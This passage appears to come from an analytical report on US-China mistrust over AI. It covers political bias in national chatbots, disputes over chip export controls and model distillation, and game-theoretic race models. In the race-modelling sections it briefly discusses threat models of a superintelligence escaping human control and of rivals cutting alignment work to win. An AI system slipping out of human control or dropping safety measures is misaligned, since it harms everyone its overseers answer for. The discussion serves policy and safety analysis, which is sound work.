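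Developers may also deliberately remove text before training begins. Pan and Xu quote a Chinese regulator's account that BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and tightened its rules for collecting web pages during a government campaign in 2025. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains that the European developers of TildeOpen, a model for European languages, screen out Russian state propaganda. They argue that Russian law suppresses dissent on subjects such as gay rights, so Russian web pages on those subjects mostly carry the state's view. That reason seems sensible, but a model built this way will differ from a Russian one by its developers' choice.

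### What American and Chinese models answer

In September 2025, CAISI, part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The political test had 190 open questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

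The ratio sounds more dramatic than the underlying rates. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one model, DeepSeek V3.1, repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers, compared with 2–3% for the American models.

CAISI also belongs to one side of the rivalry it was measuring. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs it, presented the results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". CAISI chose to test only for Beijing's narratives, so its results cannot show whether American models repeat misleading claims from Washington. The direction of the result is still credible, because Pan and Xu, who work at American universities rather than for the government, found heavy censorship with different questions.

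In CAISI's next political test, answers from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points far more often in Chinese than in other languages. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*.

The effect of language is not always in that direction. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models about Taiwan's sovereignty and found that 15 changed their stance between Chinese and English. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi scored worse in English than in Chinese on a measure that counts refusals and Party narratives as failures. Bladon and Bent found that Chinese prompts moved five of their seven chat models towards China and two away from it, a split consistent with chance.

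A model's answers can shift with the language of the question, which is an objection to saying that it has national values, since a fixed outlook should survive translation. The objection is weak for refusals, at least. Pan and Xu found that every model refused more often when questions were in Chinese, but that the model's country of origin made a much larger difference than the language. The objection is stronger for questions about disputes between states. On these, even a shared model might not give rivals a shared picture of the world, because officials in Beijing and Washington could ask it the same question in their own languages and get different answers.

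There is less evidence on newer systems. Waight and colleagues repeated three of their six studies on the newest models available when they published, and report the same results. CAISI has tested two Chinese models from 2026, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2. But the benchmarks NIST lists for DeepSeek V4 are technical, and NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capability, security and safeguards but does not test political content.

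### Do models side with their governments?

If models adopted their countries' foreign policy positions, American models should agree with American votes at the United Nations. Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, tested this on 5,555 General Assembly resolutions from 1946 to 2025. He gave four models the text of each resolution and asked them to support, abstain or oppose based only on its content, without speaking for any country. GPT-5 supported 97.3% of the resolutions, Gemini 88.5% and Claude Sonnet 77.8%. The Chinese model DeepSeek supported 37.8%, while China itself supported 84.8%.

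An AI model that approves of nearly every resolution will agree with any country that does the same, so Chupilkin also used a method that political scientists developed for real UN votes. It gives every voter a position *θ* on a line. A voter's inclination to support a resolution is *βθ* plus random noise, where *β* measures how sharply that resolution divides the two ends of the line. Resolutions that everybody likes therefore have little effect on where voters are placed. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, GPT-5, Gemini and Claude were closest to Russia for the years since 2001, DeepSeek was closest to France, and all four models were farthest from the United States.

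GPT-5's positions on the UN resolutions do not show that it favours Russia. One of the resolutions declared a right to food, and 187 states voted for it while the United States and one other voted against. Another called for the peaceful use of outer space, but its preamble welcomed a draft treaty from China and Russia. A reader who sees only the text will tend to approve of both, while a government also considers who wrote the text, what legal duties might follow and how its allies might react.

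The votes suggest that a chatbot's answers are a poor way to predict what its home state will do. Washington opposed 2,104 resolutions that both Beijing and Moscow backed, and GPT-5 supported 96.1% of them. DeepSeek opposed 997 resolutions that China had backed. Political answers can reveal something about a state when the state influences them, as with the censored topics in China, but even then they mostly reveal what it does not want its citizens to discuss and very little about whether it would keep a treaty.

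A second experiment produced quite different results from the same models. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) described two routine policies to the models, a shared platform for customs and another for reporting cyber incidents. He varied only which power supported them and asked for an approval score from 0 to 100. In half of the experiment he also asked for a short justification. The table gives the average score without a justification, then with one.

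| Model | US support | EU support | Chinese support | Russian support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 / 82.2 | 78.6 / 82.5 | 66.6 / 70.2 | 63.2 / 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 / 72.0 | 72.0 / 72.0 | 54.5 / 53.9 | 56.9 / 49.4 |
| Gemini | 85.0 / 85.0 | 83.0 / 81.2 | 49.9 / 69.2 | 36.2 / 52.2 |
| DeepSeek | 85.2 / 74.8 | 83.5 / 74.5 | 84.8 / 61.5 | 81.0 / 47.8 |

The American models rated a policy lower if China or Russia supported it. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, did the same only when it had to give reasons. One of its justifications was that Russian backing "may signal ulterior motives". Its lower ratings for policies that China supported are hard to reconcile with the idea that each country's models favor that country.

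Of these experiments, this one comes closest to mistrust itself, since a distrustful official also discounts a proposal because of who made it. The cyber platform also resembles the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026. Chupilkin notes that the discount may be justified, because a sponsor's trustworthiness can affect whether a policy works. But a user who asked for a view of the policy would get an answer that also reflected the sponsor, and might never know. The sample was small, with two policies and ten runs for each combination of policy and sponsor.

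### Could separate data make models hostile?

The economist Hung Tran has warned that national models could drift much further apart and make mistrust worse. He set out the argument in the Policy Center for the New South's *Internationally Fragmented Data Could Lead to Geopolitically Antagonistic AI* (2026), a brief from a Moroccan think tank. It runs as follows:

1. China controls the information that crosses its borders, the European Union protects personal data and polices disinformation, and the United States has few federal rules. Their bodies of data grow apart.
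2. Models that learn only from nationally approved data reproduce their country's view of its rivals, including its prejudices.
3. Officials, companies and the public come to rely on these models.
4. Mistrust deepens and conflicts become harder to settle. In military command, a biased output could even set off an escalation that nobody wanted.

Tran writes almost all of this in the conditional. He presents it as a risk and does not claim that it has happened.

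American and Chinese training data are only partly separate. Scripted Chinese articles turn up in the training text of American models, and DeepSeek has disclosed that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, according to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. Companies in both countries also use similar training methods. These similarities may be why DeepSeek sounds like its American competitors when it explains its scores. The models may still diverge, because post-training can move one away from a neutral base, as it did with Qwen.

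Tran also treats three very different kinds of law as if they had similar effects. A European rule that keeps medical records in Europe will not change a model's answers about Taiwan, but China's control of political information could, and so could a decision like TildeOpen's to leave out another state's propaganda.

There is good evidence that models from different countries produce different outputs, particularly on Chinese domestic politics, but much less evidence that those outputs are antagonistic. A model that will not discuss Liu Xiaobo is censored, but its refusal is not hostile to anyone abroad. Qwen comes closer to what Tran fears. In Bladon and Bent's test, it favoured China over the United States by 4.34 points and over Japan by 4.39, but over Indonesia by only 0.78. However, Qwen was one small model, and the other three Chinese models in the test showed no similar pattern.

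Some divergence is ordinary pluralism. Buyl and colleagues argue that neutrality is a culturally defined idea, that a variety of outlooks among models may be healthy, and that governments should worry more about a few models dominating everywhere. French and American newspapers also describe the same politician differently, and people don't treat that as a threat to peace. This reasoning fairly applies to most of the differences Buyl and colleagues measured, but not to the invented biography of Liu Xiaobo, which is factually false.

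On reliance, Tran offers no evidence. He names no official who judged another country differently because of a chatbot's answer, and none of the experiments observed officials at work. Waight and colleagues point to a growing literature in which language models changed people's opinions, so an influence on officials is plausible. But a diplomat also has intelligence reports, colleagues and long-held views of the other side. A useful test would give officials briefings from different models on the same dispute and compare their recommendations. (Researchers have had models play war games, but those experiments concern what the models would do.)

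The last claim, that reliance changes policy, therefore has no direct evidence either. Such evidence would be very hard to get, since governments rarely publish how they reached a decision and the same suspicion could have come from many other sources.

Differences between models can also feed mistrust more directly, because officials can be alarmed by a rival's chatbot without relying on it. There is some evidence of this. In April 2025 the US House Select Committee on the CCP called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security". One reason it gave in *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) was that the model covertly censors and manipulates information as Chinese law requires. The committee also accused the app of sending Americans' data to China and the company of building its model with stolen American technology. Its members already distrusted Beijing, so the chatbot's answers probably confirmed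 their suspicions.

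## Why do the great powers distrust one another over AI?

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold such talks six months earlier in Woodside, California, where Xi seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. About nine officials from each side talked for seven hours.

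The American and Chinese delegations came to the talks with different aims. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that Washington sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks. Beijing sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls, which stop China from buying the best AI chips. Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024) reported that the Americans also meant to complain about China's uses of AI, and that they urged China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. But an American official had said beforehand that Washington would not negotiate over its technology protection policies (South China Morning Post, 2024), which ruled out the subject China most wanted to discuss.

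Singer's contrast between technicians and diplomats may be a little too simple. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists China's science ministry, industry ministry and internet regulator among the participants, while officials from the State Department and the National Security Council led the American side. Still, four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese quickly turned the conversation to export controls.

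The two sides issued no joint statement afterwards. The White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese Foreign Ministry said it had taken a "stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure", in the translation by Geopolitechs, and called for the United Nations to lead on AI governance. In theory, Washington could have eased the controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. Singer notes that the United States rejected a "chips for safety" deal in 2024, and he thinks it should do so again.

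Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser at the time, later told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". A common limit on the most powerful AI would bind the United States first, since it is ahead, but China would still be taking a risk because the chip controls slow only China. If Beijing agreed to hold back and Washington later dropped the deal, China would have lost time and would still lack the chips to make it up.

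In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development and wrote that pacing it worldwide would require China's cooperation. At the same time, he wanted the United States to slow China's progress and keep its chip controls, according to The New Indian Express' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*. The Chinese Foreign Ministry replied by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

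### What China complains about

The first source of distrust is US export controls on chips. In October 2022 the Biden administration stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China, and a laboratory without such chips has trouble training a frontier model. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said in a speech that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. A commentary from RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, interpreted China's "stern stance" at the US-China AI talks in Geneva as clearly referring to the controls and predicted that they would remain a source of tension.

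Washington has loosened the controls somewhat since then. According to Fudan University in Shanghai, Reuters reported during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 that the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. Bloomberg Government's *Greer* (2026) reported that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said that day that it was up to China whether the purchases went ahead, and that the two leaders' meeting had not covered chip controls. The approvals probably build less trust than one might expect from their size, because Washington can withdraw the licences.

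China's second complaint is exclusion. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their models in China. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, wrote after a summit in Paris that American efforts to block China's technological progress were "poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation" (Fu, 2025, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*). She also accused some major countries of trying to shut down collaborative platforms. But she mentioned that China had attended Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and signed its declaration, and that more than 140 countries had supported a Chinese resolution on AI at the United Nations. China takes part in most diplomatic talks on AI, but it cannot get the best American hardware and software.

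Fu also finds the secrecy of some large companies' models more worrying than the risks of open-source AI. She was answering the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who had warned on a panel in Paris that bad actors could misuse open models. Bengio granted that open models make faults easier to find. Fu's argument suits Chinese companies, most of which release their models openly, but it doesn't depend on their interests. Chinese engineers cannot examine the inside of the leading American models, so Chinese officials have to guess what those systems can do.

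These complaints support a broader charge that Americans use safety to protect their lead. Xin Qiang, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University, told the state-run Global Times in September 2026 that governance should not lock in existing advantages or constrain other countries' development (*US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*).

### What the United States complains about

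The main American complaint concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. The weaker model picks up some of the stronger one's skills at a fraction of the cost. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but American companies object when a competitor does it to theirs, against their terms of use and through accounts that hide who is asking.

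American accusations that Chinese companies copy US AI models have grown since early 2025. After DeepSeek's success that year, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. The same month, OpenAI wrote to lawmakers that China should not be able to advance "autocratic AI" by "appropriating and repackaging American innovation" (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI's wording combines a complaint about theft with a complaint about values. Copying by a British company would have cost OpenAI just as much money but would not have prompted the complaint about autocracy.

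The White House followed on 23 April, three weeks before Trump's visit to Beijing. In a memo to federal agencies, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, described "industrial-scale" campaigns that used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’ to Distill AI*. He did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing the copying. The day before the memo, a House committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

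On 8 September 2026, two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The three American security agencies wrote that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy, and that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, China called the accusation "groundless" and accused the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry".

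At least some of the copying very likely happened, since Anthropic and OpenAI can see what accounts on their services do. The larger claims are weaker, because a government can be aware of what its companies do without ordering it. The advisory is also careless in places. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but they didn't say so.

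The fullest Chinese reply is Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), which predates the September accusation. It notes that Geoffrey Hinton and others introduced distillation in 2015, and that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley later used answers from GPT models to build their own. It argues that distillation cannot explain DeepSeek's inventions in model design, which make its systems cheaper to run. It adds that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries, and that the American company Cursor built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which it admitted only after developers found the name in the software.

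The charge of double standards has some merit, particularly over the books. The Cursor example is a poor one because Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5 for others to build on. Cursor was not fully open with its customers, but it did not need false accounts to get the model.

The American suspicion of a secret Chinese AGI programme is hard to remove, because China cannot easily prove that it has no hidden laboratory. Some American politicians also suspect Chinese talk of safety much as Beijing suspects American talk of safety. Kat Cammack, a Republican member of Congress, wrote that Beijing would be "perfectly happy to watch Washington scare America into slowing itself down", as quoted in The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*

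Many in Washington also believe that earlier deals with China, including its entry into the World Trade Organization and the cybersecurity agreements negotiated by the Obama administration, put American companies at a disadvantage. In 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking, but American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement. According to the Los Angeles Times, the fear is that Beijing will again win concessions by pleading that it is behind. Chinese officials remember the period differently. Beijing had suspended an earlier dialogue on cybersecurity in 2014, after American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking.

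Russia plays a smaller part in the mistrust over AI. It has no frontier model for others to copy or fear, and Moscow and the West would distrust each other almost as much without AI because of the invasion of Ukraine, the sanctions that followed (which also cut Russia off from advanced chips) and old worries about nuclear weapons. AI matters mainly because it may make those nuclear worries worse. Russia's wish for independence from foreign technology seems to be more a result of this mistrust than a cause of it.

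### How much do we know about what each side believes?

Most of the evidence on mutual perceptions comes from interviews and public remarks. The four Geneva participants spoke anonymously, two years after the event. Sullivan and Daniel Remler, who spoke on the record, are both former American officials. The Chinese sources are mostly scholars at universities with ties to the state, or retired diplomats such as Fu and Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington. Cui told a security conference in Beijing in September 2026 that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI. People in these positions choose their words with their governments in mind.

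Few good surveys measure mistrust between the great powers over AI. Alastair Iain Johnston and Mingming Shen edited a 2015 volume on American and Chinese opinion surveys, which indicated that each public held mistaken beliefs about the other nation's character. The surveys predate the rivalry over AI, and they cover the public far better than the few hundred people who make AI policy. Researchers would need to ask American and Chinese officials every year whether the other government would return restraint or exploit it. No such survey appears to be public, so nobody can say with confidence how much mistrust over AI has risen since Geneva, or whether senior officials share the suspicions that politicians express on television.

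Public statements at least show which suspicions are acceptable to voice. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes Sacks, who told Fox News in September that the United States could not rely on Chinese promises about AI: "we don't have trust and we can't verify". George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, told The Straits Times that China sees America's "zero sum" thinking as the main problem.

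### Misunderstanding or conflicting interests?

Some researchers who study cooperation between East Asia and the West argued in 2020, before the chip controls, that misunderstanding damages trust more than real disagreement does. Their examples are mostly about how each society pictures the other. China's social credit system is a collection of separate schemes, many of which target fraud and local corruption, but Westerners have often described it as a single score that the state gives to every citizen. Chinese regulators have banned over a hundred apps for misusing personal data, yet Americans tend to assume that the Chinese care little for privacy. Chinese people often treat the West as if it were only the United States.

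Translation can also do harm. The goal in China's 2017 AI plan can be translated as becoming either "the" or "a" main centre of AI innovation by 2030, because Chinese has no articles. English accounts usually choose "the". Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google's parent company, restated the goal as "By 2030 they will dominate the industries of AI" and attributed that claim to the Chinese government. Such mistakes are harder to catch in the United States than in China, because most Chinese AI researchers read English and very few American ones read Chinese.

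These researchers also argue that people can agree on what to do while disagreeing about why, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an "incompletely theorized agreement". A Chinese general may want humans to control nuclear launches because the Communist Party must command the army, and an American general may want the same because software makes mistakes. They can both accept the rule without agreeing on the reason for it. One objection is that rules which suit every philosophy may be too vague to bind anyone. The reply is that a rule with several independent justifications is more likely to last than a rule with one, because it still has support if people stop believing in any one of them.

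Others think the two countries' interests really do conflict. Sheng Zhonghua, a researcher at the University of Hong Kong, describes two layers of difficulty in *A 'New Yalta' for AI Governance?* (2025). The first is that each government prioritizes its own interests, because both believe that control of AI will reshape the global order. The second is distrust, which stops them from cooperating even where both would gain. On this account, better translations would help only with the distrust. Sheng recommends that the two governments bargain over specific shared interests without waiting for trust.

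The history of the chip controls supports Sheng's argument. Chinese officials who think the United States wants to keep China behind have understood it correctly, since Sullivan said much the same in 2022 and Amodei wrote it in 2026. American officials who think Chinese companies copy American models are probably also right, and learning about each other's philosophical traditions would not change either belief.

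But a country can have a well-founded grievance against a rival without having good reason to mistrust it, if mistrust means believing that the rival would exploit one's restraint. The chip controls show that Washington will hinder a competitor when no agreement forbids it, but not that it would cheat on an agreement it had signed. Distillation shows that Chinese companies break American companies' terms of use, which is different from the Chinese government breaking a treaty. The 2015 agreement on hacking is more relevant because the United States accuses China of breaking it, but one disputed case is weak evidence.

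Two governments could also understand each other's words perfectly and have compatible aims today, yet still distrust each other because aims can change and leaders can lie. Neither camp's account quite covers this possibility.

To help separate these explanations, researchers could ask American and Chinese officials to answer the same questions about AI and predict each other's answers. Large errors in the predictions would point to misunderstanding. If the predictions were accurate and the officials still expected betrayal, conflicting interests or fear of future intentions would be the better explanation. Researchers could also run an experiment in which half the participants receive accurate briefings on the other country's policies. If misunderstanding is the main cause of distrust, the briefed half should become more trusting. Serving officials would probably refuse to take part, but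 retired ones might agree, and many of them already meet in unofficial dialogues.

Events since Geneva offer rough evidence that misunderstanding about the risks was not the main source of mistrust. In 2024 the two sides disagreed about whether extreme risks were real, and that disagreement has narrowed. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own evaluations for such risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found its results similar to his company's. Yet American officials moved from blaming Chinese companies to implicating the Chinese government, and Beijing kept complaining of suppression even after Washington had approved some chip sales. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution still sees a lack of "mutual understanding", because Americans fear losing control of AI while Beijing fears that AI could help a mass movement topple the Communist Party. But each government could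 understand the other's fear without sharing it.

Events have better supported the argument that countries can reach practical agreements despite deep differences. Biden and Xi agreed in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, six months after talks in Geneva failed. In September 2026 the United States proposed a channel to China for communicating about AI incidents, and the two governments pledged further talks. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the two countries would not need to trust each other before setting up such a channel, only to recognise that they share vulnerabilities.

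## How can mistrust produce a race that neither side wants?

Slowing AI development takes more trust than setting up an incident channel. A government that slows its programme while its rival races may lose something it cannot recover, so it has to guess what the rival will do.

Game theorists study such guesses by giving each possible outcome a payoff, a number for how much a player wants it. Their two standard models of an unwanted race are the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma (also called a stag hunt). In both, each state chooses between restraint and racing without knowing the other's choice, and both states prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. If a state were certain that its rival would hold back, it would race and take the lead in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a trust dilemma it would hold back too.

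### Would a state race against a rival that had stopped?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. They define a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple, *ψ*, of its rival's capability. Suppose a state reaches a capability of 6 if it holds back and 10 if it races, and *ψ* is 2. One state's payoffs are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
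|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | −6 | −14 |
| **Race** | −2 | −10 |

Each state does 4 points better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get −10 each, although mutual restraint would have given each −6. Building trust cannot help, because even a state that is certain of its rival's restraint gains 4 points by racing. Only a change in the payoffs would help, such as a penalty of more than 4 points for racing, which would require some way to detect it.

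Catalini and colleagues conclude that rival states will cut alignment work (the effort to make AI do what people intend) to the bare minimum. They state this for any *ψ* above zero, but their formula gives a prisoner's dilemma only when *ψ* is greater than 1. If *ψ* is 0.5, the payoff is 5 for mutual racing and only 3 for mutual restraint, so by this measure both governments prefer to race and there is no dilemma.

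More seriously, the formula has no term for a disaster that would hit both states. Catalini and colleagues reason that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while misaligned AI is a prospective one. Some officials probably think this way. But leaving a shared disaster out of the formula guarantees that it will not deter either state, so the model cannot show that the danger of AI fails to restrain them.

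In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) focus on the danger that a race poses to both sides. They grant two assumptions that advocates of a race usually make: superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and states are well informed and care most about their own survival. They then give three reasons why a state that believes this should fear racing.

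1. A rival that sees the project coming has reason to attack it before it is finished, since the result could cancel its nuclear deterrent. The racing state is safe from this only if its rivals have not grasped what superintelligence means (in which case it has no need to race), if it can hide the project (hard, given the size of the data centres), or if its rivals think they can still win. In that last case the race is close and leaves no time for safety.
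2. A system that could defeat every army on Earth would be the worst possible system to lose control of. It would also have to improve very fast to get so far ahead, which leaves little time to learn how to control it.
3. If the state does keep control, the few people in charge of the system could dominate their own country too. An American victory might then end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

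A state that accepts all this does not want to race if its rival holds back, because even winning would put its survival at risk. It races only if it expects the rival to race. Trust between such states is worth building because enough of it would lead both to hold back.

Which of the two models applies depends on whether a government thinks it could survive winning the race. A government that trusts its engineers to control the machine will see an advantage in racing ahead while its rival pauses, but one that expects to lose control will see none. Believers in what Amadori and colleagues called the dominance doctrine are therefore probably in a prisoner's dilemma, while believers in the extinction doctrine are in a trust dilemma or don't want to race at all.

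The atomic bomb is the obvious historical comparison, but it fits neither model neatly. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail to build one. That remark fits a trust dilemma. Yet the Manhattan Project continued after American intelligence established in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb, and almost all the physicists stayed, though Joseph Rotblat left. The United States was still at war with Japan and already wary of the Soviet Union, so its decision to continue does not prove that it would have pursued the bomb without an enemy or rival. It does suggest that a project of that size is hard to stop once its original reason has gone.

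### How much trust is enough?

A government rarely knows whether a rival would rather return its restraint or exploit it. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd treats trust as a state's estimate of the probability that the other would rather return restraint. On this account, a state can trust a government it dislikes, and it cooperates when its estimate is above a threshold that depends on its own payoffs.

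A trustworthy rival may still race out of fear, so a government needs to estimate the probability *p* that its rival will hold back. Suppose the government values mutual restraint at 4, racing against a restrained rival at 3, mutual racing at 2 and restraint against a racing rival at 0. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is two thirds, so the government should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least that likely to do the same, and race otherwise.

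Now suppose the two governments have very different values, so each regards a world run by the other as a disaster rather than a disappointment. Being beaten is now worth −4 instead of 0. Perhaps the value of mutual racing also falls, to 0, since it may end in the same defeat.

| | Both hold back | Race against a restrained rival | Both race | Hold back against a racer | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
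| Similar values | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| Defeat is worse | 4 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 86% |
| Defeat and mutual racing are both worse | 4 | 3 | 0 | −4 | 80% |

If Washington and Beijing each think there is a 75% chance that the other will hold back, both hold back in the first case and race in the other two. They race in those cases because the possible loss is larger, even though they are no more suspicious of each other.

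Differences in values and mistrust can also reinforce each other. If Beijing realises that Washington needs to be 86% sure of Beijing's restraint, it has good reason to think Washington less likely to show restraint. Washington can foresee this and lower its estimate of Beijing's restraint in turn. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint can thus reason themselves into a race without receiving any new information about each other's intentions.

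The table also shows that differences in values decide the outcome only at intermediate levels of trust. At 50% trust the states race even if their values are similar, and at 95% they hold back even if their values are far apart. The payoffs are invented, and different ones would shift that middle range.

In general, the trust a state needs before it will hold back is *L* / (*L* + *G*). *L* is what it loses by holding back instead of racing when its rival races, and *G* is what it gains by holding back instead of racing when its rival holds back. In the first row *L* is 2 and *G* is 1, and in the second *L* is 6.

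Katzke and Futerman claim that the threshold falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, so even verification that is far from perfect would be enough to prevent a race to superintelligence. This is true only if the other payoffs stay the same. The gap doubles from 2 points to 4 between the first and last rows of the table, but the threshold rises because being beaten becomes much worse.

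Their own examples differ widely on how sure a state must be that its rival will hold back before it should hold back too. In one, the sample payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual racing, 2 for racing against a restrained rival and 0 for restraint against a racer. (This follows the order that the text describes. The last two payoffs seem to have been swapped in print, since as printed a state should hold back whatever its rival does.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will, so it should do so even if it thinks its rival will probably race. In another example, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it refrains, it sees a 20% chance that China builds one, which it considers equally bad, so it goes ahead. It would refrain only if it were at least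 90% sure that China would too. The two examples do not describe quite the same game, but the gap between 11% and 90% leaves a lot of room for disagreement about how good verification must be.

Katzke and Futerman also suggest that two rational governments might need little verification, because each would understand that the other had no reason to cheat. But in a trust dilemma, a rational government will race if it expects its rival to race, so neither government can predict what the other will do just from knowing that both are rational.

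A government may not be able to rely on its rival's promises either. In *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990), the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out that a player who intends to defect may still want the other to cooperate. In the worked example, a racing state gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival also races, so a government that has already decided to race would promise restraint just as readily as an honest one. David Sacks's complaint that the United States can neither trust nor verify Chinese promises about AI is sound game theory in this respect, and it applies equally to American promises.

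### Does it help to know how far ahead the rival is?

So far each state has had only two choices, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model in which developers choose how careful to be. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum *µ*, and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions take time. The team with the highest score builds the AI. The probability that the AI works as intended equals that team's safety level, and if it doesn't work as intended, the result is a disaster for everyone.

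A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Differences in values enter the model through *e*. Enmity is low between two states that would use a powerful AI for much the same purposes, and high between two that each expect to be subjugated if the other wins.

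Armstrong and colleagues work out what the teams would do if they knew nothing about anyone's capability (including their own), if each knew only its own, and if everyone knew everything. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *µ* = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *µ* = 2, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
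| Five teams, *µ* = 2, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *µ* = 0.5, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

More enmity and more teams make matters worse, as one would expect. It is less obvious why knowledge is dangerous. In the first row, two ignorant teams each have a 50% chance of winning. If one of them lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point. But it also adds a percentage point of risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which cancels the gain. It therefore has no reason to lower its safety.

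A team that knows only its own capability chooses a lower safety level if it is weak. In the first row, a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses 25%, while one with 1.6 chooses 80%. The stronger team usually wins, so the risk stays moderate.

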